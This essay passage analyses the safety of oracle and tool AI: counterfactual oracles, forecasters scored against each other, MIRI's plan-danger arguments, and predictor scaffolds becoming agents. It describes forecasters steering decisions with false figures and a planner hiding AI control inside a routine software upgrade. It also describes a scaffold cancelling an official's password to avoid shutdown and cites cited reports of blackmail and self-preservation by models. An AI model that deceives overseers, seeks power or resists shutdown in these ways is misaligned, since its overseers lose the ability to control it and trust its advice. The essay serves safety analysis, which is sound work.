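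The ministry might list five banks and ask which will perform best over the next year. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward based on the chosen item's final rank, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, so the third-best of five would earn 0.5. The system could also answer questions with no obvious measure of success. A funder looking for the most promising research project on a list could pay for the oracle's choice and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

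If people trust only five-bit messages, the oracle can choose among just 32 answers, which limits how much detail it can give. Asking two oracles for five bits each would distinguish 1,024 answers, but it would also let them assemble a ten-bit message that nobody had checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into parts, so that people can verify and reward the answer to each part before asking about the next.

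The list also does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since people always read the answer. If people ask the oracle whether a bank will suffer a run, it can cause one by answering "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. This rules out the bank question, because the best answer is "no" if the oracle stays silent but becomes "yes" if the oracle says "yes".

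### Forecasts for each policy

Another approach is to ask for the likely result of each available policy instead of a single forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. If the forecast is one half or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly say that infections will certainly be high without distancing and certainly low with it. The government then orders distancing, and both statements remain true. Climate scientists similarly forecast global temperatures under several scenarios for future emissions.

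This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy and no hidden factor influences both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist for each policy exactly when this kind of separation holds. In a real epidemic, people who read that infections will be high without distancing might stay at home without being told to, and the forecast would then be too high.

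The bank example also fails the condition if depositors can read the forecasts, because the chance of a run without a deposit guarantee then depends partly on the published forecast. The ministry would have to keep the forecasts private, or make them conditional on both its own policy and what depositors do. But a forecast of what will happen if depositors withdraw their money doesn't help the ministry much in predicting whether they will.

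Even when the condition holds, a forecaster scored in the ordinary way can still influence which policy people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. In a version adapted to the bank, a merger gives the bank a 50 per cent chance of survival and a loan gives it 25 per cent, and the ministry picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry chooses the merger and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20 per cent for the merger and an accurate 25 per cent for the loan, the ministry chooses the loan. The expected error falls to about 0.19, and the bank's chance of survival is half what it would have been. Nobody discovers the false figure, because the ministry never tries the merger and can check only the loan forecast, which was accurate.

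Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably keep a single forecaster honest about which option is best. One remedy is for the ministry to sometimes choose policies at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but few governments would commit to policies they expect to be ruinous. Another is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen policy turns out, but then the ministry would have to specify which outcomes are good.

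Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding accuracy after removing the part of the error that comes from chance. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first part measures how wrong the forecast is, while the second rewards steering towards predictable events. With enough results, the ministry can estimate the second part and subtract it. The method needs at least two results under every policy, so it might work for traffic, where the same choice comes up daily, but not for a war or a unique financial crisis.

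### Forecasters scored against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the ministry towards a predictable policy, because doing so makes forecasting easier for everyone by the same amount.

Suppose one forecaster reports 20 per cent for the merger while the other honestly reports 50. Under Hudson's simplest decision rule, the ministry believes the most favourable forecast for each policy, so it chooses the merger. The dishonest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.34, against 0.25 for the honest one, so it loses 0.09 points and its rival gains 0.09. If both reported 20 per cent, the ministry would choose the loan and both would get zero, but either could gain 0.09 by reporting 50 per cent instead. Both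 reporting 20 per cent is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which no forecaster can do better by changing its report alone.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the ministry chooses its preferred policy and every forecaster is honest about that policy. Forecasts for the rejected policies may still be inaccurate, since forecasters aren't rewarded for honesty about a policy that nobody tries. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

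The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and tries to maximise its expected joint score. The first assumption matters because the ministry believes the most favourable forecast. If several honest forecasters make independent errors, the ministry will tend to favour whichever policy one of them overestimated. Averaging the forecasts would reduce the problem, and Hudson proves that averaging also works with two forecasters, but only if both know the true probabilities.

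The policies also need precise descriptions. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecast that lunch will be disappointing could lead the professor to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true. Hudson shows that people can search a long list of detailed options with few comparisons, so precision need not make the method impractical.

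Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the same simulation in which an ordinary model had learned to steer a decision-maker. This time the model competed against a copy of itself. Its forecasts for all eight actions kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results. In another test, Hudson took a model that had already learned to steer and scored two slightly different predictions from it against each other. This reduced the steering faster and further than training the model where it had no influence. The results are encouraging, but the simulated world was a small random network, and Hudson names tests on real data as the next step.

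### If the system pursues something other than its score

With counterfactual oracles or joint scoring, a system that pursues only its score gains nothing by steering people. But training a model on a score doesn't ensure that the model pursues that score. The essay on counterfactual oracles and supervised learning lists this among the problems the design leaves open. A discussion below the essay compares a model that minimises the real gap between its forecast and the result with one that minimises the number the scoring program computes. The two would behave identically in every training session that gave them no opportunity to tamper with the program, so trainers could not tell them apart by their scores.

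A system might also try to maximize its score over too long a period. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from being released if it maximizes only its score on the present question. If it also counts future scores, an answer that persuades officials to give it more control could raise those scores, even though the answer itself scores nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to be "episodic", meaning that it considers each question alone. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods may produce episodic systems by default, but they are uncertain and know of no way to make this more likely.

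An oracle that forecasts an imaginary world may still have harmful motives. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and may choose an answer to impress real friends, even though the question is about fiction. They conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it ignores the effects of its answers, and that nobody yet knows how to train a system to do this reliably.

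Suppose the system's goal is to make one particular bank collapse. It can give honest forecasts for 999 other banks and forecast a 99 per cent chance of collapse for that one. The scaffold has only a 1 per cent chance of hiding that forecast, so officials will almost certainly see it, and if they publish it, a run will follow. A system that tried this with 300 banks would probably be noticed, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the scaffold would hide at least one of the false forecasts and record a large error. The counterfactual design can therefore expose repeated steering, but it offers almost no protection against a single decisive answer.

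Joint scoring is also weak against a system that will give up points to achieve another goal. If one forecaster's goal is to get the ministry to choose the loan, it can report a 90 per cent chance of survival with the loan. The ministry believes the most favourable forecast, so it chooses the loan, and the forecaster loses about 0.42 points. Two copies of the same system might not lose any points. If both have this goal and both report 20 per cent for the merger, each scores zero, as they would if both were honest.

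A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have checked in advance, so its safety depends less on its goals. A system with the goal of being released couldn't send an argument for its release if it could answer only "yes" or "no". But its answers to 1,000 questions could influence 1,000 decisions, and nobody might have checked their combined effect. Even for a single question, checking the list means working out what people will do if they believe each answer. If the question is whether a fragile bank will suffer a run, "yes" might be too dangerous to allow because it could cause the run.

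## Is a dangerous plan safer when the AI only writes it down?

Counterfactual oracles and forecasters scored against each other have less incentive to steer the people who read their forecasts. But people also ask AI for advice. If a finance ministry asks an oracle how to prevent bank runs, the answer is a plan that officials intend to carry out. That plan could do great damage even if the oracle has no hidden aims and every forecast in the plan is honest.

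Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the danger lies in the plan itself, so it matters little whether a machine or a person carries it out. In 2012, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky criticised it for neglecting tool AI.

### Why a plan that works might be dangerous

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay by Bensinger, makes the argument with a thought experiment. Someone picks a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some technological feat far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed). Bensinger expects that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

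The argument starts from the claim that hard goals require a powerful search. If an obvious plan would work, somebody would probably have tried it, so the planner has to find options that people have missed. Karnofsky had sketched a planner as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best one. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* answers that no real planner could check every action, and uses Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position within 20. They succeeded by inventing better ways to search. A planner that outdid them would have to invent even better ones, and its answer would depend partly on which plans its search method could easily find.

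Bensinger also claims that a powerful search tends to find plans with side effects that nobody asked for. Acquiring money, energy and information helps with almost any goal, and so does stopping anyone who might interfere. He calls such steps convergent instrumental strategies. He adds that people depend on food, water and air that a plan could use for something else, and that they could threaten the plan by building a rival AI.

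Suppose the ministry asks for a plan that will prevent all bank runs forever. Deposit guarantees and stricter rules make runs rarer but can't rule them out. Abolishing the right to withdraw money would, and so would giving one authority permanent control over every payment. As the goal becomes more ambitious, fewer ordinary plans can achieve it, and the remaining plans become more drastic. The planner could propose one of these without any intent to harm savers, because the ministry forgot to say that savers must be able to get at their money.

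Bensinger argues that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak, or because they come from human brains, which share many values and habits of thought. He thinks machine learning is on course to produce AI systems whose plans are closer to his random ones than to those of "a civilization of human von Neumanns", a reference to the mathematician John von Neumann.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody has counted how many workable plans are dangerous, and today's language models learn from what people have written rather than choosing plans at random. A model asked how to prevent bank runs will probably suggest deposit insurance, as most economists would. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation of machine learning. He also says it isn't obvious that systems like GPT could manage something as hard as whole-brain emulation. But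 if they could, he thinks they would probably do it through an alien process that happens to be good at imitating people, so their resemblance to human authors would offer little reassurance.

The argument does not require the planner to be an agent. In a conversation recounted in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker named John says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people wrongly place it in the AI that decides and acts. The essay concludes that the same problem arises with an oracle that only outputs plans that would work.

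A payment order has the same effect whether software sends it or an official copies it from a screen. The official has a chance to notice that something is wrong, though, and the main dispute is over how much that chance helps. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Karnofsky that he had thought about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

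### Checking a plan that nobody could have written

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people could not reliably check the plans of an AI that was better at planning than they were. It would consider options they hadn't thought of, and the consequences of its plans would depend on parts of the world they don't understand. He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physical laws they hadn't discovered. He concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before carrying it out, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field.

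Yet some answers are far easier to check than to find. Few people can solve Rubik's Cube in 20 moves, but anyone can follow a list of 20 moves and see whether it works. A simple program can likewise check a formal mathematical proof that took years to find. In both cases the test is exact, and failing it does no harm. But officials would need years to learn whether the ministry's plan had prevented bank runs, and by then it might have ruined thousands of small firms that depend on bank loans.

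Asking the planner to explain itself helps only if people can follow the explanation. Yudkowsky mentions Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose full reason for a move was a search through billions of possible continuations. He also describes a planner that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. When he wrote, people could not verify even that the protein would fold into the shape the planner described. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many protein shapes, so checking can get easier as tools improve, but these predictions would still not show whether the protein cured cancer.

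Officials can also avoid a plan's worst effects without foreseeing all of them. They could reject any step that nobody can justify, try the plan on one small bank, and stop if something goes wrong. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines based on trials, even if nobody fully understands how the medicines work. But a trial at one bank would not reveal effects that appear only when every bank adopts the plan, and some steps can't be reversed. A strict rule against unexplained steps would also exclude many of the plans that the ministry needed an oracle to find. Careful checking can therefore make an oracle much safer, but somewhat less useful.

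Yudkowsky makes the problem look harder by comparing the planner to an equally intelligent person trying to fool us, which assumes the planner has goals of its own. An honest planner would answer follow-up questions truthfully, so officials could ask how many firms would fail, who would lose money and which steps could not be undone. They might still miss a disaster that nobody thought to ask about, but they would not have to worry that the planner was hiding it.

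### Why the best plan might put the planner in charge

Stuart Armstrong goes further in *Tools want to become agents*, arguing that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could give is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". He reasons that people asking for a plan can use their own money, energy and influence, but they also control the AI, which may be more capable than all their other resources combined. This plan therefore gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

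A written plan could give the AI more control without saying so openly. Armstrong suggests that it could copy the AI's software into an agent, or make the AI an agent as a side effect of some complicated scheme. It could also arrange things so that people consult the AI often and always follow its advice. People might do this anyway, because a written plan can't react to surprises. If a plan to rescue a bank has 50 steps, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going as expected, the chance that they all do is only about 8 per cent. Officials would do much better to ask for new advice after every step, but they would then be carrying out the AI's decisions one at a time, even though nobody had given it any tools.

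Armstrong says that a tool without "a hint of agency" would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. The argument works without that motive, because a program that only ranks plans could put making people turn it into an agent at the top. The criterion it uses to rank them makes a large difference, as these invented figures for three plans to prevent bank runs show.

| Plan | Chance it works if officials carry it out | Chance officials carry it out | Chance it works once proposed |
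|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee all deposits | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Openly give the AI control of the banks | 95% | 5% | about 5% |
| Give the AI the same control through a routine software upgrade | 90% | 80% | 72% |

A planner that ranks plans by how well they would work if carried out will recommend openly giving the AI control. The officials can read this and refuse. A planner that ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed once proposed will recommend the software upgrade, because officials are less likely to notice what it does. Nobody has to program this planner to deceive, because anything that makes people more likely to accept a plan raises its rank.

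Only the second planner fits the definition of an agent, since it chooses its output for the effects it will have. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a non-agent planner could recommend giving itself power, but disguising that recommendation requires a planner that takes its readers' reactions into account.

A commenter cited in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky gives an example of such a planner. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that death is certain and near, predicting that the patient will then give up on life. The patient's death ends the disease at no cost. The report causes the outcome that earns it a high score, much as a forecast can cause a bank run.

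Some commenters on Armstrong's essay argue that ordinary requests have limits. People can ask a tool for a million paperclips and tell it to stop there, and Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Someone points out in reply that telling an AI to suggest a plan and then stop limits the AI's planning but not the plan's effects, which could include turning the AI into an agent. Google Maps avoids this problem because it can only recommend roads, and a chess program avoids it because it can only recommend legal moves. Armstrong's argument applies to planners that can propose almost anything, including changes to themselves.

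Even then, people can forget to mention something they care about. Another commenter imagines a machine with one module for each of two kinds of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the other module online to cover the cost, and the owner needs that module the next day. A request to keep the ministry in control of the banks would rule out the open transfer of power in the table, but officials would need to describe control carefully enough to rule out the software upgrade too.

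The essay gives no evidence of how often this would happen in practice. One critic suggests that useful tools will develop from earlier tools that did not turn themselves into agents, and complains that Armstrong's tools are too vague to study. A reply concedes that the claim holds in a toy example and that showing how far it extends to the real world would be "a much longer project".

### Three requests to the same oracle

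Suppose the ministry has an honest predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose. Whether the ministry gets a dangerous plan from it depends partly on what the ministry asks for.

If officials ask an AI which plan is most likely to prevent bank runs, the question itself requires optimisation. The correct answer is the plan with the best chance of success, so a perfectly honest system would return it even if it was disastrous in other respects. Training the system to be more accurate would make this worse, because it would get better at finding extreme plans that work.

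If the ministry instead asks what a careful expert would propose, the predictor has to produce a plan that such a person might write, whether or not it would work best. Experts seldom recommend abolishing withdrawals, so the predictor seldom would either. Bensinger's fear of random plans applies less here because the request limits the search to human plans, provided that the system actually predicts what a human would write. The plan would not be much better than a careful expert's, but the ministry might get it within seconds and could ask about hundreds of banks at once.

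Officials could lose this protection by asking many times and keeping the plan that looks most effective. Suppose one in 10,000 of the expert-like plans is disastrous, and that disastrous plans always look the most effective. A single request has a 0.01 per cent risk of disaster. If the ministry chooses from 100 plans, the risk rises to about 1 per cent, and with 10,000 plans it is about 63 per cent. The predictor hasn't changed, but as the ministry chooses from more plans, it gets less of what an expert would typically write and more of what looks most effective.

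The ministry could also write its own plan and ask how likely it is to cause a specified harm. The AI then doesn't search for plans, and the officials don't have to guess how the harm might happen. They can ask how likely the plan is to leave more than 10,000 households without access to money, and the forecast should include every route to that outcome, even those that nobody at the ministry has thought of. The guardrail in Scientist AI uses probabilities of harm for this reason. This makes checking easier for people who couldn't work out the consequences themselves. But the officials still have to choose which harms to ask about, and they can't check a forecast against real results if nobody carries out the plan.

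How well such a check works also depends on how the plans were produced. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful plans and correctly approves 95 per cent of harmless ones. If human experts write the plans and 1 per cent of them are harmful, only about one approved plan in 9,400 will be harmful. If an unrestricted search produces the plans and 99 per cent are harmful, as Bensinger's argument suggests, about half of the plans approved by the same predictor will be harmful. A search that favours highly effective plans could do even worse if the predictor tends to miss the harms in those plans.

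A program can also turn harmless questions into a planner by running through them in a loop. If the ministry writes a program that queries an honest predictor about a million possible plans and reports the one predicted to be most successful, it has built the planner that Karnofsky sketched, even though the predictor itself isn't searching for anything. Letting the program carry out its choices automatically adds further dangers, but it already produces dangerous plans if it only prints them.

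### A laboratory trial with novices

All this assumes that people can carry out what an AI writes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this in a field where governments worry about misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. The language models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers.

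The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with language models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

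The models did seem to help with some of the work. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. For nearly every intermediate stage that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached it was also higher among those with models. An analysis that the researchers added later estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is also consistent with no benefit.

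Participants had trouble getting accurate answers and putting them to use. The models gave clear step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes on a task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences. Participants with and without the models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, those who used the models thought they were less useful than they had at the start, while those without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

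The trial suggests that written instructions don't easily replace practical skill, which gives some protection against plans that require it. The need for skill doesn't protect against a plan for a ministry to change a regulation or transfer money, since officials already know how to do that. A trained laboratory team might also get more out of the same answers than novices did. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems that make fewer mistakes. The researchers call for more physical trials as models and their users improve.

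The participants were also trying to complete a known procedure that specialists could recognise and judge. The trial was not designed to test whether an AI could find a new plan with side effects that nobody noticed.

### How far answers can change minds

If officials check an oracle's plans, it matters whether the oracle can persuade them to accept a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

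The AI beat every group of human persuaders, including the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for a second experiment. They first practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

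| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | Lead of the AI over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the persuader group. In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

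The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 50 words per message, sent at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments don't show that an oracle will persuade people who only ask it for information. But they show what could happen if a ministry asks an oracle to argue for its own plan. The oracle could supply facts faster than a human adviser could find objections. Officials would have some advantages that the participants lacked, such as several days to decide and colleagues whose job was to disagree. The participants also gave their second rating right after the conversation, and a change of mind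 measured then may not last until a minister has to sign the order.

A low-bandwidth oracle, limited to a short list of checked answers, would lose the advantage the AI had in these experiments. A limit of about 50 words brought these models level with expert humans. That limit might not be enough for a stronger system that could choose its 50 words better. A plan for the banking system would also be hard to fit into 50 words.

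## What happens when people connect an oracle to tools and let it act?

Officials who check an oracle's plans can refuse the bad ones. A program that carries out the oracle's answers automatically removes that safeguard and makes the oracle the main component of an agent, even if the oracle has no goals of its own.

### How a few lines of code make an agent

Suppose a finance ministry has an honest predictor that only estimates probabilities. An employee could turn it into an agent by writing a scaffold around it.

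1. The scaffold stores a goal as a line of text, such as "the bank is solvent on 31 December", and a list of actions it can take through its tools.
2. It sends the predictor a description of the bank and asks, for each action, how likely the goal is if the scaffold takes that action.
3. It takes the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to its description of the bank and returns to the second step.

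If *G* is the goal and *x* is the description, the scaffold takes the action *a* for which *Q*(*G* | *x*, *a*) is highest. The predictor, *Q*, supplies the probabilities, and a single line of the scaffold chooses the action. These invented figures show one round of the loop.

| Action | Chance that the bank is solvent on 31 December |
|---|---|
| Sell government bonds | 91% |
| Borrow from the central bank | 94% |
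| Stop customers from withdrawing money | 97% |
| Announce large losses | 40% |

The scaffold stops withdrawals, since its goal doesn't mention savers. If the employee changes "solvent" to "insolvent" in the scaffold's goal, the predictor's forecasts stay the same, but the scaffold announces large losses. The goal is therefore in the scaffold's text and need not be anywhere in the predictor. Although the predictor alone isn't an agent, it forms one with the scaffold, because together they choose actions for their effects.

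The same loop can stop people from switching it off, even though no part of it has survival as a goal. Suppose an official plans to shut the scaffold down tomorrow, and the bank would be less safe without it. If cancelling the official's password is on the list of actions, the predictor will correctly predict that the bank is more likely to stay solvent if the scaffold cancels it, and the scaffold will do so. Accurate answers to the same question, asked repeatedly, can therefore produce Bensinger's convergent instrumental strategies.

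If the system is a predictor trained to continue text, the scaffold could instead write a log of what a skilled treasurer has done so far, have the predictor generate the next entry, and carry out the action it describes. The system then does what a skilled treasurer would probably do, which may be safer or more dangerous than the action most likely to work.

Yoshua Bengio accepts that people can turn a predictor into an agent. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he explained that they can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. The interviewer recalled that critics had thought it too easy to make an agent this way. Bengio agreed that his agent would work in much the same way, and said the aim was to keep the predictor's safety properties when people use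 it like this.

### Why agents might replace tools

Karnofsky pointed out that tools and agents both begin by calculating the action that would best serve some measure. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could choose to build the tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen expects them to choose the agent, because it will be worth more and will also become more intelligent.

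The economic argument for letting an oracle act is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions wants to get there, preferably without driving. Human approval also takes time, and Amdahl's law limits how much a process can speed up if one of its steps stays slow. If an official's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the number of decisions. If the official needs ten minutes per decision and the AI needs one second, they can make 47 decisions in an eight-hour day, while the AI acting alone can make 28,800.

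Branwen also thinks human approval becomes less useful as AI improves. When people first teamed up with chess programs, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve recommendations may also lose the skill to reject a bad one, as drivers lose navigation skills when they rely on satellite navigation.

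YouTube provides an early commercial example. It replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its choices bring. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was the largest single improvement in two years, because the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of steering in their simulated news service, and at YouTube it produced the commercial gain.

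The economic pressure to use agents varies greatly between tasks. A trader loses money during a ten-minute delay, but a ministry that decides on one bank merger a year loses almost nothing by taking a month, and it can't easily undo a mistake. Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the adoption of agents or even stop it, but he expects the pressure to persist and thinks people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

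### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen's second argument starts from a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. The agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof is about the best possible systems, so it doesn't show that developers will find them.

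Most of his evidence concerns choices that a program makes while it learns or calculates. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to study next. A program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat would learn faster if it could request more pictures of cats.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose the ministry wants to know, to within a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest share of savers' deposits it must guarantee to keep them calm. With guarantees chosen at random, it would need roughly 1,000 observations. If it could choose each guarantee after seeing the last result, always trying the middle of the remaining range, it would need ten.

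But only some of these choices affect the outside world. Today's language models already choose which parts of a text to concentrate on, which changes only their own calculations, and a predictor can do this without choosing any answer for its effects. Trying out guarantees on real savers, by contrast, could cause the bank runs that the ministry wants to prevent. Many of Branwen's examples therefore show that predictors benefit from flexible computation, which does not make them agents in the sense that matters for safety.

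His best example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first reached a professional level by learning to predict moves from records of human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions the records didn't contain. Go is unusually suitable for this because a computer can simulate it exactly and play millions of games without harming anyone, while nobody has an equally accurate simulator of a banking system.

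In his reply in the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio distinguishes between what to predict from existing data and which experiment would teach us the most. He points out that a good predictor can also help answer the second question, since its probabilities are enough to calculate an experiment's information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty).

Suppose the ministry thinks rumours and real losses are equally likely explanations for why savers panic, and it can afford one survey. The first survey would come out positive 90 per cent of the time if rumours are to blame, and 10 per cent if losses are. For the second, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. The ministry starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. The first survey would remove about 0.53 bits on average, and the second only 0.03. A scaffold can do this calculation and recommend the first survey, even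 though the predictor has no goals that depend on the result.

Bengio and colleagues would let a scaffold use tools on the predictor's behalf, but only to answer the current question more accurately. The results could enter the predictor only as further evidence. Their safety argument would no longer apply if developers also trained the predictor on the effects of its own tool use. The proposal answers part of Branwen's objection, because the system can look things up and run experiments. It leaves open whether a system that learns this way would keep up with a rival trained directly on the results of its own actions.

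### Agents since 2023

Most of Branwen's evidence dates from before 2020, and companies have since built agents much as he expected. In his conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes the rapid growth in agents' abilities to advances in reasoning and the commercial value of automating human work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said AI companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build the most powerful agents they can.

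Spending on this scale suggests that companies expect agents to be valuable, though it doesn't show that agents already earn more than tools would. A company may also build agents because it fears falling behind, which would pressure its competitors even if the gains never came.

Wiblin recalled in the same interview that models from a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. They needed a lot of extra training before they could act usefully. A simple loop around a predictor always works in principle, but it worked badly with those models, and companies changed the models as well as the programs around them.

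Current models have also behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on simulated blackmail and self-preservation by its Claude models, and a 2026 study in which AI systems with incomplete objectives resisted shutdown. They attribute this behavior to both training on human writing and reinforcement learning, so these cases don't show how a predictor trained by their method would behave in a scaffold.

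### A readable goal

Companies could still meet this demand by building agents around a predictor, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this would be safer than training an agent directly. Developers would write the goals and the rules for choosing actions in the scaffold, where people could audit them. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the goals are spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read reliably.

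In the bank example, an auditor could read the scaffold's line about solvency and notice that it doesn't mention savers. The employee could then correct the line in a minute, without retraining anything. The auditor could also see which forecasts led the scaffold to stop withdrawals, and test those forecasts against records of other banks. If a trained agent had stopped the withdrawals, the auditor might have to guess whether it was protecting the bank, following a habit from training or pursuing something else.

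This advantage depends on people using it. No auditor will read the full log of a scaffold that makes 28,800 decisions a day. The line stating the goal can look sensible even when the best way of achieving that goal is terrible. Real scaffolds may also become long and complicated, especially if AI writes them. And if the core is an ordinary text predictor, reading the scaffold will not reveal the motives of whatever character the model is imitating.

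Bengio also said in the interview that if developers train a separate system to propose actions, and it learns how the predictor judges them, it may find actions that the predictor wrongly considers safe. He compared this to jailbreaks, the prompts that people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions. His remedy is to use one network for both jobs and train it not to exploit questions on which its own judgement of harm is uncertain. That might work for a company that controls both parts, but it can't protect a predictor from an outsider who trains a separate agent against it.

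### The intelligence forklift

A second reply is that an agent's intelligence can come from a model that only predicts text. In Windows on Theory's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares language models to forklifts. He is much weaker than a champion in strength competitions, but together with a forklift he could lift more than she can. Similarly, a text-predicting model can supply intelligence for whatever goals a person or another AI program brings to it.

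*The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, a follow-up essay, supports this with an estimate of the training behind models such as ChatGPT. Developers trained the model to predict text for a trillion or more steps, then to follow instructions for fewer than a million. On this estimate, prediction used more than 99.9 per cent of the computing, and perhaps 99.9999 per cent. If intelligence mainly reflects the amount of computing, nearly all of the model's intelligence came from learning to predict a fixed collection of data. Acting in the world and waiting for results would be far too slow to provide a trillion training steps.

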